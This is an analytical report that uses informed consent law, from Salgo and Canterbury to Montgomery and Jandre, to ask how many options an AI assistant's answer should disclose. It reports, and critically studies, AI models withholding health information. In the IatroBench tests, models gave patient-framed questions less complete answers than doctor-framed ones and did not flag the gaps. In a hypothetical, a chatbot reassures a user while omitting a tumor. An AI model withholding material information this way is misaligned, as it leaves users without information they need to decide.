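# How many options an AI assistant should disclose: what informed consent law and its evidence suggest

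## What is informed consent, and why compare it with an AI's answers?

Informed consent is the rule that doctors must give competent patients enough information to make a decision before they agree to medical treatment. A related rule protects people who take part in medical research. A doctor who treats a patient skillfully can still be liable for telling the patient too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* dates the rise of informed consent to the twentieth century and contrasts it with an ancient Hippocratic text that told physicians to conceal most things from the patient.

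No doctor can tell a patient everything known about an illness, so the rule requires deciding which facts and which other treatments the patient must hear about. Conversational AI systems that answer questions and give advice ("assistants") raise a similar problem. When someone asks what to do about back pain or a dispute with a landlord, the answer may name one option or nine. Here, an option is a course of action, an explanation or a view that an answer could present, and an answer's range is the number and variety of options it does present. Doctors and judges have argued for about seventy years over how much to tell patients. Whether their conclusions help with assistants depends on how similar the two situations are.

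### The parts of informed consent

In *Informed Consent*, the ethicists Beauchamp and Faden (1995) list the usual five parts of informed consent. Disclosure is what the clinician tells the patient, and comprehension is what the patient understands afterwards. Voluntariness means that nobody else controls the choice. Competence is the ability to understand and decide. The last part is consent itself, which Beauchamp and Faden define more strictly as authorization. The patient must intentionally permit a professional to do something, and going along with a plan is not enough. They distinguish this from institutional consent, which is approval that satisfies the hospital's or the law's rules. A thoughtful minor can fully authorize a treatment without giving legally valid consent, and an adult can sign a valid form after understanding almost none of it.

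Doctors have tended to reduce informed consent to disclosure. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI assistants, because their answers consist entirely of disclosure. A reader may still understand only two of the eight treatments an answer lists.

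### From battery to negligence

American courts first handled these disputes as battery, the wrong of touching someone without permission. *What Medical Risks Should Physicians Disclose to their Patients?* (Ciortea, 2017) describes *Mohr v. Williams*, a 1905 Minnesota case in which a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. During surgery, the surgeon judged her left ear to be worse and operated on that one instead. The court awarded her damages. Nine years later, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, Judge Cardozo stated the broader principle that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what happens to his own body, and later courts built on it.

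The phrase "informed consent" comes from *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees* (1957), which Open Casebook's *The Patient-Provider Relationship* reprints. Martin Salgo, aged 55, had cramping pains in his legs. His surgeon recommended an aortography, in which doctors inject a contrast fluid into the main artery and take X-rays to find a blockage. Salgo woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralyzed. The doctors admitted that they had not explained the details of the procedure or its possible dangers. A California appeals court held that a physician breaches his duty by withholding facts that the patient needs for "an intelligent consent". It went on to allow for frightened patients, for whom a full list of remote risks might do harm. With them a doctor could use some discretion, "consistent with the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent".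 So the phrase entered the law in a passage about how far a doctor may hold back, and the court did not say how to reconcile the discretion with the full disclosure. (It overturned Salgo's award of $213,355 on another ground, a faulty instruction to the jury about inferring negligence.)

*Salgo* also widened what doctors had to disclose. The history section of the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* says the court treated the duty to disclose risks and alternatives as a natural extension of the older duty to say what the treatment was. Katz and Holder, in *Informed Consent*, say the resulting doctrine covers alternatives in both diagnosis and treatment, as well as the consequences of having no treatment.

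In 1960 the Supreme Court of Kansas, in *Natanson v. Kline*, moved these cases from battery to negligence, the failure to take the care that the law requires. Battery had never suited them well, since most of the doctors meant no harm and had withheld information in good faith. A patient who had agreed to an operation could now sue over what the doctor had left out. Three decisions in 1972 then made the doctrine prominent, above all the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence*, which shifted the standard for disclosure from the profession's customs toward the patient's need for information. Patients sue over consent much less often than over ordinary malpractice, but Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, judges that the consent rules have more directly affected how the medical profession behaves.

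Courts now measure disclosure in one of three ways:

- Under the professional practice standard, a doctor must disclose what competent members of the profession would disclose in the circumstances.
- Under the reasonable-patient standard, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant to the decision.
- Under the subjective standard, a doctor must disclose what this particular patient would think significant to the decision.

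Information is material when it is likely to matter to the decision, as judged by whichever standard applies. Ciortea uses an invented case to show how much the choice of standard matters. Paul breaks his wrist, and his doctor offers a splint or surgery but doesn't mention that surgery carries a rare risk of a slightly stiff finger. Other surgeons might well leave the risk out too, and many reasonable patients wouldn't be concerned about it. But Paul plays the piano in the local orchestra, so it would probably matter to him.

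### What an assistant's answer can range over

Medical consent is mostly about treatments, while people ask AI assistants several kinds of questions. Many are about what to do. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives the example of a visitor to a new city who wants dinner and gets a list of the restaurants within ten minutes' walk.

Other questions call for possible explanations. In *Defensive AI*, the physician David Gringras imagines a woman with persistent headaches, odd peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss who asks a chatbot whether she should worry. The chatbot mentions eye strain from screens but omits a tumor of the pituitary gland, which fits her symptoms and calls for an urgent scan.

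People also ask AI assistants contested questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. The assistant can give one verdict or lay out several positions with the reasons for each.

Consent law fits these unevenly. It applies most directly to courses of action. It also applies to explanations, since a doctor must tell the patient the diagnosis, and since a patient who doesn't know of a possible explanation can't consider the courses of action that depend on it. The woman with the headaches will not ask for a scan to rule out a tumor she has never heard of. The law offers little guidance on contested views, because there is no treatment to accept or refuse, and no profession has the standing to settle whether eating meat is wrong. Only people's general interest in making up their own minds carries over.

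### The case for the comparison

In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the average patient understands little of medicine and ordinarily has only the physician to turn to, yet has to live with the result. It held that a real choice requires a chance to weigh the available options and the risks of each. Much of this also applies to someone who asks an AI assistant about a lease, a lump or a pension, since they cannot easily check the answer and will bear the consequences of acting on it.

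If nobody mentions an option, it also drops out of the decision unnoticed. Villiger uses expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, which has four steps: identify the options, identify the possible outcomes of each, estimate how probable and how valuable each outcome is, and pick the option with the highest total of probability times value. An assistant can help at every step, but the later steps cover only the options identified in the first. Suppose an answer lists two options worth 6 and 7 to the user and leaves out one worth 9. The user correctly picks the option worth 7, and nothing in the calculation shows that a better option would have been worth 2 more.

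Villiger does not conclude that people should distrust short lists, because searching has costs and it is rational to stop once the best option so far is worth more than the expected result of continuing. But Villiger concedes that people usually do not know these values. A user's sense of what other options exist will often come from the AI answer that gave the list, and a confident list of two suggests that there is little more to find.

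Judges have also applied medical disclosure rules to other kinds of advice. In *O'Hare & Ors v Coutts & Co* (2016), a wealthy English couple sued their private bank over investments that had gone badly. The bank argued that the usual professional test should decide how much an adviser must explain. The judge disagreed and drew on *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court decision that requires doctors to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. One reason was that the expert evidence showed little agreement among financial advisers about how to handle a client's appetite for risk, so a professional test would have left the matter to each adviser's attitude. The couple still lost because the bank had explained the investments fully. The precedent is also weak. Mondaq's *Playing devil's advocate* reports that the Court of Appeal, in a claim against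 a solicitor, later tried to limit the use of *Montgomery* outside medicine, reasoning that the decision rested on the doctor-patient relationship and changing social attitudes to it.

Gringras comes closest to applying consent law to assistants. In *IatroBench*, a set of test cases, Gringras (2026) found that five AI models gave fuller information when a question was framed as a doctor's than when it was framed as a patient's, though the paired questions also differed in wording and some clinical details. *Defensive AI* argues that companies could owe damages for such omissions. Most of that argument rests on a different doctrine, under which someone who volunteers to help must do so carefully. To address proof of harm, Gringras borrows the *Canterbury* test of whether a prudent person would have decided differently if properly informed, and applies it to a user whose symptoms suggest cancer.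 That test concerns whether silence caused an injury, so it leaves open how many options an answer should contain when there is no emergency.

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes using language models to support a doctor's disclosure in medical consent. The patient talks a decision over with the model, then a physician reviews the exchange and obtains the consent. This report instead puts the assistant in the doctor's place, including for questions that have nothing to do with health.

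### Where the comparison strains

Informed consent gets part of its force from patients' rights over their bodies, and an AI assistant that gives advice doesn't touch anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two ways of checking for cancer without consent. A testicular exam is a serious violation, while studying a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk may not be a violation at all. But the duty to inform largely no longer depends on touching. Ciortea cites *Matthies v. Mastromonaco* (1999), where the court based the need for consent on self-determination rather than on a right against unwanted contact. So the near-absolute veto that patients have over their own bodies doesn't apply to an assistant's advice, but the reasons for telling people their options mostly still do.

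The lack of a procedure to authorize weakens the comparison more. In *Canterbury*, the duty to disclose arises when a patient must decide whether to undergo a particular treatment, and that decision determines what information is material. Many questions to assistants don't involve a decision, or involve one that the user never mentions. Somebody who asks about the side effects of statins may be considering a prescription or writing a school essay. Without a known decision, it is much harder to judge what is material, especially in explanations and discussions of contested views. The comparison is closer when an assistant acts on the user's behalf, such as by making a purchase, because the user then has something specific to permit or refuse.

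Users can easily ask an AI assistant follow-up questions. Allen and colleagues point out that patients hold questions back for fear of wasting the doctor's time, and that a language model removes most of that pressure. A model's first answer can therefore name the options briefly and leave the detail for those the person asks about, which this report calls two-step disclosure. The first answer still has to name the options, because a person can hardly ask about one without knowing it exists. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) observes of the *IatroBench* results that the answer given to a patient does not reveal what the model has withheld.

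The *Canterbury* court assumed that the patient had nowhere else to look for information. Most users of an AI assistant can run a web search, try a rival system or ask a friend, which makes the comparison weaker on average, but not for everyone. Gringras reports that people in areas without adequate hospital access ask AI systems more than 580,000 health questions a day. Gringras also argues that a reassuring partial answer can remove the worry that would have sent a person to a doctor. A person reassured in this way may not look at other sources, even when they are available.

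Scale is a consideration on the other side, because a developer's training choices shape the answers that everyone gets from the same system, and asking it again may well produce the same gap. A doctor who habitually leaves out an option affects only that doctor's patients, and a second opinion may repair the omission. According to Gringras, OpenAI says that forty million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day. An omission that mattered to one in ten thousand of them would affect 4,000 people a day. Scale doesn't weaken the comparison with informed consent, but it means judging a general policy rather than a single conversation.

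Finally, doctors owe their patients a settled legal duty of care, and developers of AI assistants so far owe users nothing comparable. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, says US law has not settled what standard of care should govern general-purpose AI systems that give guidance on illicit drug use. Gringras acknowledges that no federal statute or regulation requires an AI system to give complete health information. Still, MedCity News (2026) reports the view that a "not medical advice" disclaimer might not protect a company whose marketing encouraged patients to treat the answers as diagnostic guidance. All this makes the comparison less useful for predicting what courts will do. But a developer could still choose any of the three standards as a rule for how an assistant should answer, and the lack of a legal duty doesn't affect whether it would be a good rule.

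## Should the profession decide what is disclosed, and who would that be for an AI?

The professional practice standard, the oldest of the three, lets doctors as a group decide what patients are told. To apply it to an AI assistant, a developer would first have to decide which group to consult.

### Natanson and the need for experts

Irma Natanson's surgeon removed her left breast in 1955 because of cancer. Pathologists found no sign that the cancer had spread to the lymphatic system, but the surgeon sent her for cobalt radiation as a precaution. She later sued the radiologist, John Kline, alleging that an excessive dose had destroyed skin and muscle and killed part of her ribs. Kline testified that he knew the treatment carried a "calculated risk", but Natanson and her husband said he had not mentioned any danger.

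The patient in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960) wanted the judge to tell the jury that a doctor must disclose every hazard he knows of. The Supreme Court of Kansas ordered a new trial because the judge had given the jury no instructions on disclosure, but it thought the patient's proposed instruction too broad. It limited the duty to what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose in the same or similar circumstances, and it treated the manner of disclosure as mainly a matter of medical judgment. Yet the same opinion starts from "thorough-going self determination" and forbids doctors to substitute their own judgment for the patient's by deception. The court did not explain why doctors' opinions about disclosure should limit a patient's self-determination.

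A patient who sues under this standard has to prove what the doctor said, that a competent doctor would have said more, and that the missing information would have changed the decision. Anyone who was in the room can testify about the conversation. But jurors can't know what competent radiologists usually tell their patients, so the patient needs a doctor to testify about that.

Kline's case was unusual because he had said nothing about the risks. The Kansas Medical Society supported his request for a rehearing, but the Supreme Court of Kansas refused it and clarified the rules of proof. A patient needs an expert to show that a doctor's disclosure fell short. If the doctor disclosed nothing, the patient can show a breach without an expert, though the doctor may bring experts to justify the silence.

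The same court applied these rules in *Collins v. Meeker* (1967) to two surgeons who had operated on Billy Collins for a hernia. Dr. Meeker admitted that he had mentioned no dangers, so Collins could pursue that claim without an expert. Dr. Mastio testified that he had described the operation and the expected results and had asked whether Collins had any questions. He couldn't recall all the details, but his testimony was enough for the court to require expert evidence against him. The rules therefore made it harder to sue a doctor who gave a vague explanation than one who gave none.

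### Bolam and Bolitho

English law gave doctors even more discretion. John Bolam entered a London psychiatric hospital with depression in 1954 and received electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. The convulsions drove the heads of both thigh bones through the sockets of his pelvis. *A responsible body of medical men* (MDDUS, 2021) reports that six earlier patients at the hospital had suffered fractures from the treatment, but nobody had warned Bolam of the risk.

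The expert witnesses in Bolam's case disagreed about whether to warn patients of the risks. Bolam's expert said he always told patients that they might break a bone. *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)* (Brooke, 2015), a judge's account of the period, reports that one of the hospital's doctors would not mention the risks unless the patient asked, because he did not want to give a mentally ill person a chance to refuse the only helpful treatment. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even when other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

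*Bolam* goes further than *Natanson*. *Natanson*'s "reasonable medical practitioner" standard suggests roughly one answer about what to disclose, but *Bolam* allows several, so a patient could lose even if most of the profession agreed with him.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) shows how this works. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. A doctor failed to come when nurses called her, and Patrick suffered a cardiac arrest that left him with severe brain damage. The hospital admitted she should have come, but she said she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway even if she had. The court had to decide whether that would have been negligent. Five experts said any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three disagreed. The trial judge had doubts about the three experts' reasoning but thought he could not substitute his own view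 for theirs, and the family lost.

The House of Lords upheld that result but added that a judge may reject expert opinion in the rare case where it cannot withstand logical analysis. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) gives an earlier example, *Hucks v Cole*, in which a doctor did not give penicillin to a patient whose skin infection could lead to blood poisoning. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same, but the courts still found him negligent. One of the appeal judges said that a court must look hard at a gap in professional practice when doctors knowingly run a grave risk that they could cheaply avoid.

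The judge who gave the main opinion in *Bolitho* said expressly that he was not considering the disclosure of risks, so using the *Bolitho* qualification to test what doctors tell patients extends the case. UK courts have had less need for that extension since 2015, when *Montgomery* removed the disclosure of risks from the *Bolam* test. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that *Bolam*, with the *Bolitho* qualification, still governs diagnosis and treatment. The court also kept a professional test for deciding which alternative treatments are reasonable.

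### An even split in the United States

American states divide almost equally between the professional and reasonable-patient standards, and Hall sees no clear trend toward either. The states' highest courts are also split about evenly, although people sometimes assume that judges favor the patient's point of view and legislatures the profession's.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" that summarize and try to clarify areas of American law. Its members approved one on medical malpractice in May 2024. Hall was one of the reporters who drafted it. The reporters first tried to blend the two standards. The project's advisers disliked the result, and the reporters then set out each standard separately without endorsing either.

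The Restatement's version of the professional standard is less deferential to doctors than *Bolam*. Whatever other doctors think, a doctor must normally explain the general nature and purpose of a treatment, answer the patient's relevant questions truthfully, and provide information he knows the patient reasonably wants. For everything else, the test is what competent doctors regard as acceptable. A doctor can't defend an omission by showing that it is common if the profession disapproves of it.

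A Restatement does not change a state's law until the state's courts or legislature adopt it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) predicts that states will adopt the new volume at different times and to different degrees. It describes a parallel change in the general malpractice standard, from customary practice toward reasonable care, which sometimes lets juries override custom. It predicts that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

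### Are the standards converging?

If doctors come to believe that they should tell patients what matters to those patients, competent doctors will disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and the choice of standard will matter less. Hall thinks this may be happening, because medical schools and medical ethics now emphasize the patient's point of view. He admits that this is somewhat speculative and that he hopes it is true. The Restatement's notes also cite early studies that found few differences in how doctors talked to patients across states with different standards.

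Those studies are weak support. Doctors might talk to patients similarly under the two standards because the standards require similar disclosures, or because few doctors change how they talk in response to either.

Kohn, in *Informed Consent in the New Restatement on Medical Malpractice*, is less optimistic. Her main example is that medical trainees in many places still perform pelvic exams on unconscious women without their consent, and that many medical communities accept this. She also sees the law moving slowly toward the reasonable-patient standard and fears that the Restatement will stall this shift by treating both standards as equally sound. But she agrees that the two standards are converging to some extent. She would have preferred the Restatement to include, in its main text or official comments, a statement that the professional standard requires doctors to consider what patients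 want to know.

The pelvic exams were done without any consent, so they provide little evidence about how many risks or treatments doctors mention when they do ask for it. But they show that many doctors can accept a practice that horrifies the patients who learn of it, so the choice of standard matters. The choice also matters in court, because the professional standard relies much more on expert witnesses, who make a case more expensive to bring.

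### Objections to professional custom

In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell patients. If most doctors have never thought about whether to mention a risk, a court could mistake their silence for a deliberate practice. A witness testifying about the custom might only be describing what he would do.

In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords applied *Bolam* to the disclosure of risks. According to Brooke's account of the case, a retired neurosurgeon testified for the defense about his own habits. Between the ages of 30 and 40, he told patients about the risks he had read about in books. In his forties, he told them about the risks they might face in his hands. In his fifties, he gave no warnings because he believed there was no risk in his hands. His testimony shows how much one expert's idea of good disclosure can change, though the trial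 judge didn't accept all of it as a proper standard for neurosurgeons.

The D.C. Circuit also said that patients vary so much that a general custom could hardly fit them all. Its most fundamental objection was that the standard lets doctors decide what to disclose, when the purpose of disclosure is to let patients decide about treatment. The surgeon in *Canterbury* did not mention a one percent risk of paralysis, partly because he thought it might deter patients from surgery they needed. A professional standard would protect him if other surgeons shared that view, even though the chance that patients would refuse is a reason to tell them.

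The court held that experts are usually needed to identify the risks of a treatment and the consequences of going without it, but not to decide whether a risk would matter to a patient.

### What the standard gets right

Doctors can more easily find out what other doctors disclose than guess what a jury will later decide a patient would have wanted to know. Kohn reports this as the usual complaint against the reasonable-patient standard. The UK Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *McCulloch*, where it feared that letting judges decide which alternatives were reasonable would complicate the doctor's task and encourage defensive medicine.

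Doctors who fear lawsuits may also disclose too much. A defense witness in *Sidaway* was an Iranian doctor who had moved to North Carolina. Brooke remembers him breaking off to beg the judge not to impose American practice on English doctors. He then described the long printed lists of rare outcomes that his patients had to read before consenting. A professional standard gives some protection to a doctor who leaves out an item that no competent colleague would mention.

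The other main argument for letting the profession decide is expertise. Someone has to know which treatments work and which dangers are real before anyone can ask what the patient wants to hear. The *Natanson* court also adopted *Salgo*'s allowance for frightened patients, and a doctor who has met the patient can judge better than a court whether the patient needs it.

Predictability would also help developers, who have to test an assistant on many questions before releasing it. They can at least ask specialists whether competent members of their field would have mentioned a given option.

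### Could experts in the field stand in?

For an AI, the most obvious substitute for the profession is the experts in whatever the user asks about, such as doctors for back pain and lawyers for a lease. *Bolam* has spread beyond medicine, and isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a reference page for surveyors, calls it the accepted test of negligence for professionals in all fields.

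But choosing the experts often means choosing the options. The *Natanson* court compared a doctor with others "of the same school of practice", whereas an assistant belongs to no school. A surgeon, a physiotherapist and a pain psychologist would probably list different treatments for a bad back. A lawyer might tell a tenant about a claim for the deposit, while a mediator would suggest phoning the landlord. Some questions, such as where to have dinner, fall under no profession.

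Professional habits also developed under conditions that don't apply to an assistant. A doctor with a short appointment may leave out a fourth treatment because explaining it would take time needed for the first three. An assistant can add it in one sentence. But the doctor has examined the patient and may have ruled that treatment out for a good reason. An assistant that copied the doctor's short list would be adopting a judgment based on an examination it had not done.

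*Bolam* would also set a low bar. Suppose a developer asks eight specialists whether an answer about back pain should mention supervised exercise. Five say it must, and three, with defensible reasons, say it need not. An answer that leaves exercise out would pass, as in *Bolitho*. That may be a fair way to decide whether a doctor should pay damages, since the law shouldn't punish someone for following one respectable school of thought. But it is a poor way to design an answer, because the developer already knows that most of the specialists want exercise mentioned and that doing so would add only one line.

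*Bolitho* suggests that it's better to ask the experts for their reasons as well as their votes. Their reasons would show whether they left an option out on medical grounds, such as that it doesn't help people with this condition, or because people might choose it.

### Could AI developers be the profession?

The other candidates are the companies that build assistants. Some already publish rules for how their models should answer. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* say that models should, by default, not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. They also call for thorough but efficient answers and discourage redundant text.

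Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, makes sharing relevant information the default. Claude can depart from this for reasons that include the information not being useful enough, the danger it could pose to third parties, or a legitimate reason for withholding it from the business deploying Claude. Anthropic also warns Claude against needless caveats. The closest guidance on alternatives is that Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken and then respect the person's decision. Neither company sets a general number of options for an answer, though both have separate rules for contested political questions.

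The two companies' rules lean toward different legal standards. OpenAI's rule on withholding depends on what would change the user's understanding, which is closer to the reasonable-patient standard. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for how Claude differs from a human. This resembles the professional practice standard, except that the professional is an ideal one. Because Anthropic's test relies on human professions, it cannot show that developers are a profession with their own disclosure standard.

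For now, such documents are better described as company rules. The hospital in *Bolam* won because doctors from outside the case supported what its staff had done, and it could not have won by producing its own handbook. When a developer writes the rule, trains the model on it and judges the results, no outside body of opinion is involved. This matters for the exception for business reasons. A company may have a sound reason to keep a customer service bot from discussing rival products, but a similar business reason would be a strange defense for a doctor who left out a treatment.

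Agreement among several developers would not fully solve the problem either. If they all gave short answers because users rate short answers highly, that would be a common practice, but nobody would have judged it adequate for people making decisions. The D.C. Circuit's worry that silence could be mistaken for custom applies here too. A published rule is also only an aim and does not show that a model shares relevant information. The *IatroBench* results are a reason to check whether it does.

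Publishing a company's rule is still useful, because outsiders can compare its assistant's answers with the rule. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a doctor may be liable for departing from a professional custom of disclosure, but denied that the custom limits the duty to disclose. Similarly, breaking a developer's rule could count against an assistant's answer, but following the rule would not prove that the answer was good enough.

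Developers are experts in how models behave. They know whether users read to the end of a long answer and whether a model can reliably ask a follow-up question, but they have no special knowledge of which treatments help a bad back. Specialists can list the possible options and say what is known about each. Neither group has special authority to decide which options would matter to the person asking.

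## What would a reasonable person want to be told?

The reasonable-patient standard starts from what the person deciding needs to know. American judges worked it out most fully in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

### Canterbury v. Spence

Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist when he developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he needed a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury didn't object or ask what it involved. His mother asked Spence by telephone whether the operation was serious, and he replied "not anymore than any other operation".

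The day after the surgery, in February 1959, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralyzed from the waist down. A second operation helped somewhat, but at the trial nine years later he still needed crutches and was incontinent. Spence testified that about one percent of laminectomies lead to paralysis even when the patient doesn't fall. The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial and left a jury to decide whether a one percent risk was large enough that Spence should have disclosed it.

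Some earlier courts had called for "full" disclosure, which the D.C. Circuit thought unrealistic for doctors and mostly unnecessary for patients. The court raised another objection to professional custom. The law holds doctors to a special standard because they use special skills, but deciding whether to tell a patient about a danger often takes no medical skill. The court reasoned that doctors should meet the ordinary standard of reasonable care for that decision.

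The court accepted that patients would be best served if doctors had to disclose whatever each patient would find significant, but it doubted that doctors could know what that was. It settled on the reasonable-patient standard, which considers only what the doctor knows or should know about the patient's position.

A risk can be material under this test even if it would not by itself make a patient refuse treatment. The court rejected some writers' proposal that doctors disclose only risks that would, because two risks together might lead a patient to refuse when neither would alone. But doctors need not mention dangers most people know about, such as infection after surgery, or dangers the patient has already discovered.

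The significance of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. The court listed some earlier decisions:

| Undisclosed risk | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Disclosure required |
| Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| Loss of hearing | 1% | Disclosure required |
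| Perforated esophagus | 0.2% to 0.4% | Doctor not liable |
| Aplastic anemia, a failure of the bone marrow | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

The eye case looks out of place because it came from Kansas, where *Natanson*'s professional standard applied. The D.C. Circuit said no bright line separates significant risks from insignificant ones.

### Montgomery v Lanarkshire

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, especially around the shoulders. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders are too wide to follow. Staff can usually free the baby with simple maneuvers. In about 1 in 500 cases of shoulder dystocia the baby suffers a nerve injury that can disable an arm, and in fewer than 1 in 1,000 a trapped umbilical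 cord cuts off the baby's oxygen.

Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention shoulder dystocia. McLellan thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small and that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan testified that she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, and it took 12 minutes to free him. He has cerebral palsy and a paralyzed arm, both of which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

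The Scottish courts applied *Bolam* and found for the health board, concentrating on the tiny chance of a grave injury to the baby. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replied that shoulder dystocia is itself an emergency, involving frightening and sometimes dangerous procedures for the mother. Montgomery therefore needed to hear about the 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia. McLellan's reason for keeping silent also counted against her, because if most women would have chosen differently once they knew, the information was clearly material.

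Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court allowed a narrow exception for information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. The judges added that percentages alone can't settle whether a risk is material, because that also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient values the benefits, and what the alternatives are.

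Courts elsewhere in the Commonwealth had already moved this way. In the Canadian case *Reibl v Hughes* (1980), an operation with about a ten percent risk of stroke left a patient paralyzed about eighteen months before he would have earned a pension. In a passage quoted by Alexi, a legal research service, Chief Justice Laskin treated the pension as relevant to whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would have declined surgery at that time. A patient's position therefore includes work and money as well as health.

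The second limb comes from the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood, and a surgeon, Christopher Rogers, offered to operate on it. The operation triggered inflammation in her left eye, and she lost the sight in that eye too. The risk of this was about 1 in 14,000. Infection and retinal detachment were more common, but only this complication could leave her blind in both eyes. Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications, and had asked whether something could cover her good eye during the operation. She never asked whether surgery on one eye could harm the other, and some doctors believed Rogers needed to warn her only if she had asked exactly that. The court found for Whitaker and suggested that any reasonable person with one good eye might have considered the risk significant.

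### Whose values does the reasonable person have?

Ciortea objects that the standard generally assumes patients in similar circumstances weigh risks and benefits in the same way. Because they don't, a judge or jury has to decide what the reasonable patient cares about. Lady Hale, who wrote a separate opinion in *Montgomery*, suspected McLellan of considering vaginal birth morally preferable to a caesarean. But she also asked what benefits of a vaginal birth could outweigh avoiding the risks to mother and child. Some women would have had an answer, and she accepted that a woman who greatly valued natural birth was entitled to choose it.

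Deciding which facts are material requires less agreement about values than recommending an option does. Two women who would make opposite choices could both want to know that a caesarean was available and why it might be safer. Materiality is harder to judge when a fact matters only to people with a particular commitment. Most patients don't care whether a capsule contains gelatin from pigs, but some Muslims, Jews and vegetarians would refuse it. The second limb of the test protects them only if the doctor knows, or should know, of their commitment.

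### Jandre and Wisconsin's reversal

Another worry is that the duty to inform has no natural limit. In June 2003 Thomas Jandre was drinking coffee when it began to come out of his nose. His speech slurred, the left side of his face drooped, and he felt dizzy and weak in the legs. The emergency doctor, Therese Bullis, considered several explanations, including a stroke and Bell's palsy (inflammation of a facial nerve). A scan ruled out bleeding in the brain but could not detect a stroke caused by a blocked artery. To check for a blockage, Bullis listened to the arteries in his neck with a stethoscope, a method she later called "very, very poor". She diagnosed Bell's palsy and sent him home without telling him that the hospital could examine the arteries more reliably with an ultrasound. Eleven days later he had a major stroke, and doctors found that one of the arteries in his neck was 95 percent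 blocked.

A jury decided that the diagnosis had not been negligent but that Bullis should have told Jandre about the alternative, and it awarded the Jandres about $2 million. In *Jandre v. Wisconsin Injured Patients & Families Compensation Fund* (2012), Bullis's insurer argued to the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a doctor who has reached a reasonable diagnosis need not discuss tests for unrelated conditions. A divided court upheld the verdict. In the lead opinion, Chief Justice Abrahamson wrote that the duty to inform depends on the patient's condition rather than the doctor's diagnosis. *Jandre* is especially relevant to an assistant that offers explanations because the dispute was about an explanation the adviser had considered and rejected.

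Cook reports in *Supreme Court Issues Split Decision Expanding Liability of Physicians* that the dissent considered the jury's two findings inconsistent. Abrahamson disagreed, since a competent doctor might choose either test and a patient might still want to know that the other test was more reliable.

A commentary in The Hospitalist warns that under patient-focused standards a plaintiff can tell the jury that a reasonable patient would want an exhaustive discussion of every possible diagnosis. Bullis's list included multiple sclerosis and several rarer diseases, but the lead opinion did not require her to go through all of them, and Wisconsin's statute already excluded extremely remote possibilities that might alarm a patient needlessly. Several facts together made stroke material: Jandre's symptoms were unusual for Bell's palsy, a stroke could be devastating, Bullis's method of excluding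 it was weak, and a better, painless test was available.

The jurors also knew the outcome. Lawsuits over disclosure usually follow a bad one, which invites hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once it has happened. Abrahamson replied that courts trust juries to follow instructions in every other kind of case. She cited *Kuklinski v. Rodriguez* (1996), in which a jury cleared a doctor who had not mentioned a brain scan, even though the scan might have prevented the catastrophe the patient suffered. That verdict shows that jurors can resist hindsight bias, but not how often they do.

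Wisconsin's legislators narrowed the duty in response to *Jandre*, according to the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance. Under *2013 Wisconsin Act 111*, doctors only have to disclose what a reasonable physician in the same or a similar specialty would know and disclose. They no longer have to discuss alternative treatments for conditions outside their diagnosis. Bullis would probably have won under this law.

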